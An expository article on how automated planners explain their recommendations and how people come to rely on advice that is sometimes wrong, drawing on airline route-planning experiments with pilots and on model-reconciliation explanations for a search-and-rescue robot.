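# How AI planning advice is explained to people, and how people rely on planners that are sometimes wrong

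## What a planner recommends, and how its advice can be wrong

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A program that finds such a sequence is called a planner. Researchers have built planners for delivery logistics, lift control, manufacturing and other uses. Sometimes a machine carries out the plan. In other cases the planner is part of a decision-support system, software that recommends an action or a whole plan, and a person makes the final choice.

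The person receiving the advice has to know when to refuse it. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, point out that earlier work on explaining plans to such users assumed the advice was always optimal. In complex settings it isn't, and people new to a task have little knowledge to help them catch the errors. Researchers are therefore interested in what a system should show alongside its advice, and whether people then follow the good steps and reject the bad ones.

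### The planning problem

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. A state describes the situation at one moment. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before anyone can take it), effects (what it changes) and a cost. In an example from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a package has to get from Paris to London by truck. The preconditions of "drive" are that the truck is in one city and that the city is connected to the next, and its effect is to change the truck's location. One plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Planning researchers usually write such problems in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

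In symbols, following Das and colleagues, let F be the set of facts that can be true or false. A state s is the subset of F that is true at the moment, I is the starting state and G is the set of facts that make up the goal. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it makes true, eff⁺(a), facts it makes false, eff⁻(a), and a cost c(a). Someone can take the action in state s only if s contains all of pre(a), and the next state is then

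s′ = (s without eff⁻(a)) together with eff⁺(a).

A plan π is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that can run in that order from I and ends in a state containing G. Its cost is the sum

C(π) = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ),

and a sequence that misses the goal has infinite cost. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost, or any of them if several tie. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey of the field, use a slightly looser definition in which the cost of an action can also depend on the state. That is convenient when the cost is lateness, because the same action may cost nothing at one minute and three units a little later.

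### Soup and salad

Suppose one cook has two orders. The salad takes 2 minutes to chop and 1 to plate, and is due at minute 4. The soup takes 1 minute to start, 4 to cook unattended and 1 to plate, and is due at minute 6. The cook does one thing at a time. A plan's penalty is the total number of minutes its orders are late, with no credit for being early.

| Order of work | Salad ready | Soup ready | Minutes late |
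|---|---|---|---|
| Start soup, chop salad, plate salad, plate soup | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Chop salad, start soup, plate salad, plate soup | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Chop salad, plate salad, start soup, plate soup | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The best plan starts with the soup, because it then cooks by itself for four minutes, which is long enough to make the salad, which takes three. A cook who goes by due times would see this as a mistake, since the salad is due first and hasn't been started. Chopping the salad first looks sensible, but it makes at least two minutes of lateness unavoidable. To see which first step is better, the cook has to work out the rest of the plan, or at least enough of it to know when the soup will finish.

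### Three kinds of fault

An invalid plan cannot be carried out or does not reach the goal. "Start the soup, then plate it at minute 2" is invalid because the soup has not finished cooking. A computer can catch this fault by stepping through the plan and checking every precondition, provided someone has written the problem down formally. Corrêa and colleagues used a checking program called VAL to test language models, which do not guarantee valid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of 360 new tasks, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planner. GPT-3.5, several model generations older, had solved none. VAL cannot check a to-do list in ordinary prose, so the reader has to. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people working with language-model agents on everyday tasks and concluded that plausible-looking plans can lead users to trust an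 agent that is wrong.

A suboptimal plan reaches the goal less efficiently than the best available plan. Finishing the salad first is suboptimal because it takes three minutes longer than necessary, but the plan still passes a validity check. Showing that a plan is suboptimal requires a more efficient plan to compare it with, and finding the most efficient plan is harder than finding one that works. For the 245 tasks above, any valid plan counted, whether or not it was efficient.

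The remaining fault lies in the planner's description of the task. Suppose it lists the soup's cooking time as 1 minute instead of 4. With that figure, the salad-first plan has the soup served at minute 6, exactly on time, and no plan can do better. The search has made no error, but in the real kitchen the soup is three minutes late. A cook who knows how long the soup takes could catch the mistake, but a better search algorithm or a validity check against the same description would not.

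Cooks can also misunderstand the task. A cook who believes that the soup needs constant stirring will expect the soup-first plan to deliver the salad at minute 9, five minutes late, and will prefer to finish the salad first. That choice is reasonable given the belief, but the belief needs correcting.

### Why a sequence is harder to judge than a label

Much of the research on explaining AI grew up around classification, where a program attaches one label to one case, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. A wrong label on one scan doesn't affect the next scan, but errors in a plan compound. The cook loses two minutes by chopping first, and more by plating the salad before starting the soup.

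There may also be more than one right answer. If the soup were due at minute 9, all three orders in the table would be on time, and a cook could ignore "start the soup" without any harm. An experimenter who marked this as a rejection of good advice would be counting a preference as a mistake. Das and colleagues avoided the problem by setting delivery times that allowed only one optimal solution. This made responses easy to score, but most kitchens are less constrained.

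Following or refusing a recommended step changes the problem the planner has to solve next. Once the salad is chopped, the plan that would have finished on time is no longer possible, and the planner must plan again from a worse state. Two people who start the same task with the same planner can therefore get different recommendations a few steps later, so comparing how often each followed good advice can mean comparing responses to different choices.

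A planner's best first step is optimal on the assumption that optimal steps follow, but people often don't take those steps. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem in studying chess advice. The same problem arises with the cook who stirs. If that cook follows the first recommendation, starts the soup and then stands over it, the salad will be five minutes late. If the cook finishes the salad first, the soup will be only three minutes late. Narayanan and colleagues therefore value an action by its immediate reward plus the result to expect when this particular person, rather than a perfect player, carries on. By that standard, the planner's best first step is poor advice for the stirring cook unless something comes with it to change what the cook does next.

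### Kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues describe explanation as an exchange that begins when the user asks either "why this plan?" or "why not that one?". The answers to these questions draw on different information.

A subgoal-based explanation gives the recommended action and the intermediate result it serves, as in "chop the tomato for the salad." Das and colleagues tested this kind in a kitchen game. A causal-link explanation gives the later action or condition that the step makes possible, as in "start the soup so that it can be plated."

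A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this plan and not that one?". *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that adds the user's alternative as a constraint and has the planner solve the problem again, so the user can compare the results. In the kitchen example, the user would learn that if the salad is made first, the soup is ready at minute 9. A related kind of explanation shows users which of their wishes can't be met together. For example, no plan that plates the salad before starting the soup can have the soup ready by minute 6.

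Model reconciliation explains a plan by telling the user where their understanding of the task differs from the planner's model. The cook who stirs the soup needs to be told only one fact, that the soup cooks unattended.

Any of these can be wrong if the planner's description of the task is wrong. If the soup's cooking time were mistakenly entered as 1 minute, the cook would get the clear but false contrastive answer that finishing the salad first makes nothing late.

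### Measuring reliance

People over-rely on a planner when they follow wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is right and better than their own choice. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. For a planner that recommends one step at a time, Das and colleagues measured this with two percentages: the share of optimal recommendations that people carried out, and the share of suboptimal ones that they avoided.

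Here is an invented example. Three cooks each receive 40 recommendations, of which 32 are good and 8 are bad.

| | Good steps followed (of 32) | Bad steps avoided (of 8) | Handled correctly (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook A | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Cook B | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Cook C | 32 | 0 | 32 |

Cook A followed 28 ÷ 32 = 87.5% of the good advice and avoided 2 ÷ 8 = 25% of the bad. Cook B followed 62.5% of the good advice and avoided 75% of the bad. Cook C followed every recommendation, including all the bad ones, and still has the best total of the three. When most of the advice is good, a cook who follows all of it gets a high overall score, so both percentages are necessary.

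Even the two shares leave something out, namely what the cook would have done unaided. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 20 of them had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. This allows a narrower pair of measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance looks only at cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right:

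relative AI reliance = switched to the right answer ÷ (switched to the right answer + stayed wrong).

Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = stayed right ÷ (stayed right + switched to the wrong answer).

Suppose Cook A would have chosen 24 of the 32 good steps without advice. The advice could then help only on the other 8, and Cook A followed it on 4 of those, so relative AI reliance is 50%, well below the 87.5% of good recommendations Cook A followed overall. Suppose also that Cook A began with the right step on 5 of the 8 bad recommendations and kept to it on 2 of those 5. Relative self-reliance is then 40%.

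Asking people for their own choice before showing them advice is easy with a single question but awkward in a game with dozens of steps. In the kitchen game, the recommendation was on the screen from the start of each turn, so the share of good advice followed includes steps that players would have taken without it. A player who avoids a bad step may still not pick a good one, so Das and colleagues also measured lateness.

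It also matters whether reliance is counted per plan or per step. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct. Someone who accepts a ten-step plan with one bad step, for example, has followed nine good recommendations and one bad one, but recording only that they accepted the plan doesn't show this.

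### Trust is something else

Many experiments also ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does with the advice. Even calibrated trust, which means trusting good plans and distrusting bad ones, is an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues list other things that affect reliance, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. A cook with six orders waiting may follow a planner without much faith in it. Another cook may trust the planner highly because it usually recommends what they were about to do.

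In experiments, people's reliance on an aid can change while their trust ratings do not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge whether images were more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. Willingness to switch to the aid's answer drifted slightly upwards in the first group and slightly downwards in the second, though only the difference between the groups was statistically reliable.

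In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a task closer to planning. Students steered a ship to avoid collisions, and an adviser recommended turns that were right 87.5% of the time. Students' trust in the adviser correlated only weakly with how often they followed its advice. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it.

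People can also distrust an adviser and follow it anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a language model and told them the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. On the fifth question, 61% of that group still switched to its position. Afterwards these students rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. The 61% overstates the model's influence, because each student had felt unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues put the rate of switching by chance at about 40% across the experiment. The students also gave their ratings after hearing the last correct answer, so they may have had a higher opinion of the model while they were still talking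 to it.

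## Airline route planning: experienced pilots and a computer's poor suggestion

The students in that experiment were unsure of the answer before they heard the model's view. Airline pilots looking at a weather map know a good deal about what a storm may do next, so they should be better able to reject bad advice about it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and another 1,800 in military aircraft.

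The pilots had to change a route in mid-flight. An airliner takes off with a flight plan that sets its route and altitudes, but crews often have to amend it because storms move, traffic builds up or equipment fails. The new route should be safe, quick, comfortable and fuel-efficient, and no formula settles how much of one goal to give up for another. In the soup-and-salad kitchen, by contrast, plans were judged only by lateness.

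### Three versions of one program

The pilots worked with the Flight-Planning Test Bed, an experimental program that ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed each leg of a route with its expected turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program.

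In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigational fix (a named point on the map) to the next, and the program calculated altitudes, fuel and timing. The constraints version could also search for the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. This first suggestion used default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

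Pilots in the automatic group therefore got a short explanation with the advice. The experimenter told them which limits the suggestion was based on, and that they could accept it, keep the original route or plan their own.

Each session took three hours, about half of it training. All the pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route or direction that the automatic version recommended.

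| Case | Choice counted | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's route, close to the storm's northern edge | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's eastern route, between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

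### Where the advice was sound

The computer helped most in Case 2. A line of thunderstorms lay across the route, and pilots could fly around either end. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots (40%) went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. In the constraints group, only three pilots opened it, but nine of the ten still went north, so the computer's good advice protected pilots who hadn't checked the winds.

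In Case 1 the storm tops reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb to only 33,000. All 30 pilots went round to the north. The computer's route saved fuel by turning towards the destination soon after passing the storm. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding tool, 18 took this route. Six of the other 10, who sketched their own routes, stayed further north. Layton and colleagues thought all of these routes were reasonable, but wanted to know why the groups differed so much.

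The experimenters traced the difference to how sketching worked. Pilots drawing one leg at a time had to zoom in on the point where the route could turn. There they saw how close the next leg passed to the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Most pilots with the other two versions looked at a finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine. The experimenters had made the same oversight. They had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that this prediction applied to Case 1.

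Case 4 had no single right answer. The northern route around an isolated storm near Dallas was shorter, but the storm was drifting northeast, and pilots have a rule of thumb to pass upwind of thunderstorms. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took 3 minutes longer. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra margin was worth it. A pilot who turned down the computer's northern route was expressing a preference, so the case is weak evidence about reliance.

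### Case 3: a forecast treated as fact

Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area between Cheyenne and San Antonio, with tops from 28,000 to 43,000 feet. A pilot could take a western or an eastern route. The western route had some moderate turbulence in its last third. The eastern route ran between two large, severe storms and passed extremely close to where an intense storm was forecast. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown and merged across the route.

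Layton and colleagues built the case from real weather data and picked it because they knew the program would handle it badly. The program treated the forecast as certain. If every storm moved exactly as forecast, the eastern route would avoid all rain and turbulence, so the program recommended it under the default limits. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program recommended the western route.

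The error was in the planner's description of the task, like the wrong cooking time for the soup. What the explanation stated was accurate, because the eastern route did meet both limits if the forecast held. A pilot who checked the suggestion against that reason would have found nothing wrong.

One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten in the constraints group and four of ten in the automatic group.

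### How pilots arrived at the poor route

Those four pilots probably did not simply accept the route on the screen. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group, which chose the poor route most often, worked out routes in more than one direction in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group.

The think-aloud records give a better account. One pilot in the automatic group compared the computer's route with the original before looking at any weather. After looking at the weather, he sketched a western route himself, but he rejected it when he found moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet for the last third of the flight. He then went back to the computer's eastern route. Several others in his group did much the same, though some got the western route by relaxing the limits and asking the computer again.

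Layton and colleagues identified two problems. First, the pilots rejected a whole route on one criterion, without comparing it with the alternative on all the relevant criteria. Second, seeing no other candidate, they returned to their original route and showed no sign of having considered what the storms beside it might do.

The displays probably made this easier. The turbulence forecast showed the western route's drawback, but pilots had to realize for themselves that the eastern route was risky because the forecast might be wrong. They were capable of recognizing this. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report on the same project, describes a debriefing in which each pilot judged the full range of possible routes. The four pilots in the automatic group who had picked the eastern route concluded that it was a very poor choice.

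Those four pilots over-relied on the computer, but Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" too shallow an explanation to guide a designer, because it leaves out what the pilots looked at, what they compared, and when they began to favour the computer's route again. The pilots did not accept that route blindly, since they had spent several minutes building an alternative.

Pilots who sketched their own routes also sometimes chose poorly. Only one of them chose the eastern route, and he did so without any suggestion from the computer. He planned leg by leg, going from Pueblo to Amarillo because that kept him further from a nearby storm, then choosing the next fix in the same way. Each choice was defensible, but together they took him between the two severe storms. In the debriefing, he too preferred the western route. Another sketching pilot went east around the entire storm system and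 used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route.

### How much ten pilots per group can show

Smith, McCoy and colleagues described the same experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* and wrote that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The figure is correct, but it compares 4 of 10 pilots with 1 of 10. If the version of the program made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). Layton and colleagues reported significance tests for the route choices in Cases 1 and 2, but not for those in Case 3.

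The comparison between the automatic and constraints groups is even weaker, with a difference of one pilot in Case 3. This comparison bears most directly on timing, because both groups had a computer that could find routes but differed in whether the first route appeared unasked or on request.

By December 1991, Smith and McCoy had tested 27 of the 30 pilots. Their interim counts for Case 3 were 4 of 10 in the automatic group, 1 of 7 in the sketching group and 0 of 9 in the constraints group. The published count for the constraints group is 3 of 10. One more pilot could have raised the count by only one, so something else must have changed, perhaps the rule for deciding which routes counted as the poor one. Going by the interim counts, the trouble seems to come from showing a route before anyone asks for it, but going by the published count, asking for a route was almost as risky.

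The evidence from Case 1 is much firmer. In each group with a route-finding tool, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route, compared with two of ten in the group that sketched. Layton and colleagues put the probability of differences that large arising by chance below 0.004. The computer's advice clearly changed which routes pilots chose. Case 3 can reasonably be read as showing that the advice led them to choose bad routes, though the think-aloud records support this reading more than the counts do. The experiment also included only one poor suggestion, and the automatic group had already seen two sound ones by then.

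### Experience, and a second group of experts

Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done, or their previous experience with computers. With 30 people, only a strong relationship would have stood out. All 30 were professionals, so the experiment couldn't compare them with beginners, as studies of chess advice do. But it does show that thousands of hours of flying didn't prevent the error.

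Airline dispatchers also plan routes, preparing flight plans on the ground and helping crews revise them. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers. The researchers asked when the computer's suggestions influenced a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse, and how the dispatcher's thinking changed.

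Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) then drew on both samples, 57 people in all, in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a recommendation shown early, while people are still working out the problem, can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. When the recommendation is poor, it can strongly push them towards a poor decision. This describes what happened to the pilot who compared the computer's route with the original before he had looked at any weather, and only later considered where the storms might go.

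According to the magazine Aerospace America, Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of a route-planning program called Flyways in mid-2020, and its dispatchers accepted 32% of the program's suggestions. The program sends alerts while a dispatcher is planning a route, so the dispatcher usually already has a plan in mind. This acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the dispatchers were right, which depends on how many of the rejected suggestions were better than the dispatcher's own route and how many of the accepted ones were worse.

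### Brittleness and the person in the loop

Engineers call a system brittle when it works well in the situations its designers foresaw but fails in others. Smith and colleagues described several causes. Designers may not foresee every situation. They may knowingly use a simplified model to save time or money, or because nothing better is available. They may also misjudge how the program will behave in a situation they did foresee, or make a mistake when building it.

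The Test Bed's designers knew that forecasts are uncertain, but the program in Case 3 did not reason about that uncertainty. An airline using such a program would usually rely on the pilot, who makes the final decision, to catch bad suggestions.

Smith and McCoy argued in 1991 that this principle is too simple to design by. If the computer were perfect, there would be no reason to keep a person involved. People are kept involved because designers are fallible, but pilots and dispatchers are fallible too, and they have time to consider only so many routes. Smith and McCoy wanted designers to list the situations likely to arise and predict what the program and its user would do in each. Case 1 shows how demanding this is, since the experimenters missed an effect that they had predicted in general terms.

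### Showing the advice later

If early advice shapes how people see a problem, one remedy is to let them plan before they see the advice. Pilots who had already studied the storms and drawn a route would compare the computer's route with their own and with what they had noticed while drawing. Case 1 gives some support for this, because the pilots who drew their own routes were the ones who thought about the storm moving.

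The drawback is that people have to do the first part without help. Pilots in the sketching group missed headwinds, made repeated attempts and, in one case, chose a detour that used 24% more fuel. Comparing their routes with the computer's would correct some of those mistakes, but it would not recover the time spent on them, which a crew heading towards a storm may not have.

Layton and colleagues suggested instead that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm and leave the choice to the pilot, who would have to look at the weather to make it. In Case 3, the computer would then have shown the western route from the start, as an equal option. They also suggested that the computer could warn pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or not show such a route at all. They saw a risk that pilots given a fixed set of routes might consider only those and miss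 a better one, or fail to notice that a suggestion was bad.

Later researchers tested delayed advice in other settings, mostly with simple tasks and people who were not experts. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) summarises this work. Researchers either showed the recommendation only after the person made an initial decision or made people wait for it. They call these measures cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think about the problem for themselves. The measures work, but they make the system less pleasant to use and give people no support while they think independently.

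Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also delayed the advice, in order to measure reliance, so participants had already committed to an answer when they saw it. The pilots in the automatic group saw a suggested route before they had formed a view. Those experiments may therefore understate how much people rely on advice that they see first.

Zhang and colleagues looked for an alternative to giving pilots either early advice or no help. They worked with 32 professional pilots on diversions, in which a flight can't reach its destination and the crew must pick another airport. They consider the flight-planning study by Smith and colleagues the closest to their own. But they say the three versions of the Test Bed in that study represented increasing amounts of automation, whereas they wanted to compare different kinds of support.

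One version of their system worked only in emergencies, when it ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three. Coloured highlights marked any criterion that an airport barely met or failed, such as having enough fuel left on arrival. A second version ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems nearby, such as a wet runway, so that the pilots would already know their surroundings if something went wrong. It never recommended an airport. A third version combined the two, with highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The fourth had no AI support.

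Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, from the suggested airport to the facts that might support it. Many airlines train pilots to reason forwards, collecting facts and options and weighing the risks before deciding. With the continuous highlights, pilots thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they accepted this support more readily. Decisions were faster when the system combined the highlights with recommendations. Pilots still saw advice as soon as an emergency began, but they had already been looking at the airports for some time. Zhang and colleagues also found that this forward reasoning could be disrupted, so the benefit was not entirely reliable. When asked what they wanted from such a system, pilots tended to prefer help with gathering information quickly over recommendations.

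## Search and rescue: explaining a plan by correcting the user's picture of the task

The program that recommended a route between two Texas storms treated the forecast as certain, while the pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong. In a collapsed building, the planner may have better information than the user. A robot inside can map the rubble as it moves, but its commander outside may have only a blueprint from before the collapse. The robot's best route can then look like a pointless detour to the commander.

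*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argued that explanations should start from the mismatch between the planner's description of the task and the user's picture of it. Earlier planners mostly justified a plan using only their own description. That helps an engineer who knows the description well, but not someone who pictures the task differently. In model reconciliation, the planner looks for the differences that make its plan seem wrong to the user and corrects as few of them as possible.

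### Two maps of one hospital

In this invented example, a robot at the entrance of a damaged hospital has to reach a ward as quickly as it can. These are the possible routes.

| Route | Minutes | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 3 | Clear | Blocked |
| Courtyard | 5 | Clear | Blocked |
| Loading bay | 8 | Clear | Clear |
| Back stairs | 10 | Clear | Blocked |
| Hole in the kitchen wall | 12 | Solid wall | Clear |

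The robot heads for the loading bay because the quickest open route on its map goes that way. The commander expected it to take the main corridor and doesn't understand why it is going the long way round.

Call the robot's model M_R and the commander's M_H. Strictly speaking, M_H is the robot's estimate of what the commander believes. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. For the loading-bay plan,

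C(π, M_R) = C\*(M_R) = 8, but C(π, M_H) = 8 and C\*(M_H) = 3.

The plan is optimal in the robot's model but five minutes too slow in the commander's, so it needs explaining.

To compare the models, the planner writes each one as a list of separate statements. These cover what is true at the start, what the goal requires, and the preconditions, effects and cost of every action. Let D be the set of statements on which the two lists differ. An explanation E is a subset of D, and M_H + E is the commander's model with those corrections made. Chakraborti and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation as

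the smallest E ⊆ D for which C(π, M_H + E) = C\*(M_H + E).

An explanation is "complete" if no other plan looks better to the user once they have accepted its corrections, though they may still be wrong about many other things.

### Searching for the smallest correction

In the hospital, D has four members, one for each route on which the maps disagree. The search goes through them as follows.

1. Start with the commander's map unchanged. The main corridor takes 3 minutes, so the loading bay is not the best route.
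2. Make one correction at a time. With the main corridor blocked, the courtyard is quickest at 5 minutes. Any of the other three corrections leaves the main corridor open at 3. All four attempts fail.
3. Make two corrections at a time. With both the main corridor and the courtyard blocked, the loading bay is the quickest route left, and the search stops.

The robot therefore tells the commander that the main corridor and the courtyard are blocked. It leaves out the back stairs and the hole in the kitchen wall, because both routes take longer than 8 minutes and can't affect the choice.

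The search tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first set that works is the smallest. But n differences can be combined in 2ⁿ ways, and testing each combination means finding the best plan in a new model. Chakraborti and colleagues saved time by first trying corrections that bear on the planner's own plan or on the plan the user expects, which here means starting with the main corridor. Even so, in a block-stacking puzzle the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

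Minimal explanations leave out more in some tasks than in others. To imitate a user with gaps in their knowledge, the researchers randomly deleted preconditions and effects from the planner's description of the task. With ten deletions, one to three facts were enough to justify a plan in the block-stacking and planetary-rover problems. The delivery problems had only five deletions, but the explanation had to include four or all five of the deleted facts.

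A method that needs less computation reports only the differences that concern actions in the plan. For the hospital robot, that would explain nothing, because both maps show the loading bay as clear and the commander's mistake is about routes the robot did not take.

A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this sees no point in the tucking step until they are told that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. If the user later learns that the torso must be down too, the plan looks faulty again, because it seems to lack a lowering step.

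A longer explanation prevents this by telling the user that the torso must be down and that tucking the arm lowers it. No remaining difference can then make the plan look wrong. Finding such explanations was often far slower. One block-stacking problem took 1,101 seconds, compared with 19 for the minimal explanation. In the hospital example, the two facts are already enough to ensure that nothing else could make the plan look wrong, because everything they leave out concerns slower routes.

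### When the planner is unsure what the user believes

The method needs a model of the user, and a planner may have only a rough one. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) extends the method to this case. The planner can look for an explanation that works for every set of beliefs the user might hold, though this explanation may include things the user already knows. The planner can also ask the user what they know. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether the commander has heard about the courtyard could mention it anyway or check first.

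*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) describes a way to learn, from people's reactions, which messages make a robot's behaviour understandable. The data came from 38 of 45 crowd workers; the other seven were excluded because they had found nothing puzzling in the unexplained behaviour. In one scene, the robot took a fragile box to an inspection station. The learned model predicted that people would find this reasonable once they heard that fragile boxes need inspecting there. They could work out for themselves that this box was fragile. A search that counts missing facts, and assumes that users learn only what they are told, would have included the box's fragility in the explanation.

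People may also find some explanations more useful than others of the same length. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) examined kinds of correction that the theory treats as equivalent. Its results suggest that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions. The search could weight corrections by preference instead of counting each as one.

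### "Why not my way?"

A minimally complete explanation justifies the plan against every alternative, but the commander may have only one in mind. If the commander asks "why not the main corridor?", the robot can answer with a single fact and need not mention the courtyard unless the commander suggests that route next.

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision-support system of the same name for planning the response to a fire. In its example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, dislikes the plan on the screen and enters an alternative. The alternative can be incomplete, listing only a few actions and their order. The chief wants to deploy both small and big engines, post on social media and also address the media in person.

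Let Π be the set of plans that would satisfy the chief. A minimal contrastive explanation is then the smallest set of corrections E for which

C(π′, M_H + E) ≥ C\*(M_R) for every plan π′ in Π.

In other words, after the corrections, none of the chief's plans appears to have a lower cost than the planner's. To find E, RADAR-X builds a version of the chief's model that allows only plans containing the requested actions in the requested order. It then adds corrections until no such plan is possible. In the example, one correction is enough: a social media post removes a condition that the chief's media address requires. The two kinds of engine also can't go out together, but the explanation omits this because the first correction already rules out the chief's alternative.

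This search looks for alternatives that can't work. If an alternative would work but cost more, RADAR-X reports the difference, and the chief can still insist on the alternative or ask for a fuller explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues designed it this way because the person is in charge and may have preferences that nobody has entered into the system.

RADAR-X also treats the alternative as a clue to those preferences. It can plan again with a large penalty for each requested action it drops, so that the new plan keeps as many as possible. In the example, it kept the small engines and the media address. The chief might have cared more about the big engines, so the system can instead show which requests clash and let the chief choose between them. Finding the clashes took about 30 seconds, and producing the explanation took 51 seconds.

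*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* also allows for users whose picture of the task differs from the planner's. Its method plans again with the user's alternative as a constraint, without trying to correct the user's picture. Suppose a firefighter tells the commander about the hole in the kitchen wall, and the commander asks for a route through it. The robot can plan that route and report that it takes 12 minutes instead of 8. The planner doesn't have to guess what the commander believes, but the comparison still relies entirely on the robot's map.

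*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies this approach to tasks in which quantities change continuously, such as a robot's battery charge as it drives. Users can ask why the plan doesn't use one action instead of another, or why an action can't come before or after a certain time. They can also rule an action out or limit how often it occurs. For each question, the program makes a new plan and compares it with the original, for example by duration and number of steps. A web tool based on this work repeats the process to look for the best version of the user's alternative and lets people try two different planners.

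A negative answer is harder to trust when a task involves continuous quantities, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a task has a plan. If the planner finds no way to recharge the robot before minute 5, there may be none, or the planner may have missed one. Sarwar uses a separate analysis to try to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists. Without this step, a tool could reject a suggestion that would work.

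### What people did with the corrections

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested model reconciliation with human participants in a 2019 follow-up, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used simulated search-and-rescue maps, and the robot's map showed rubble in different places from the commander's.

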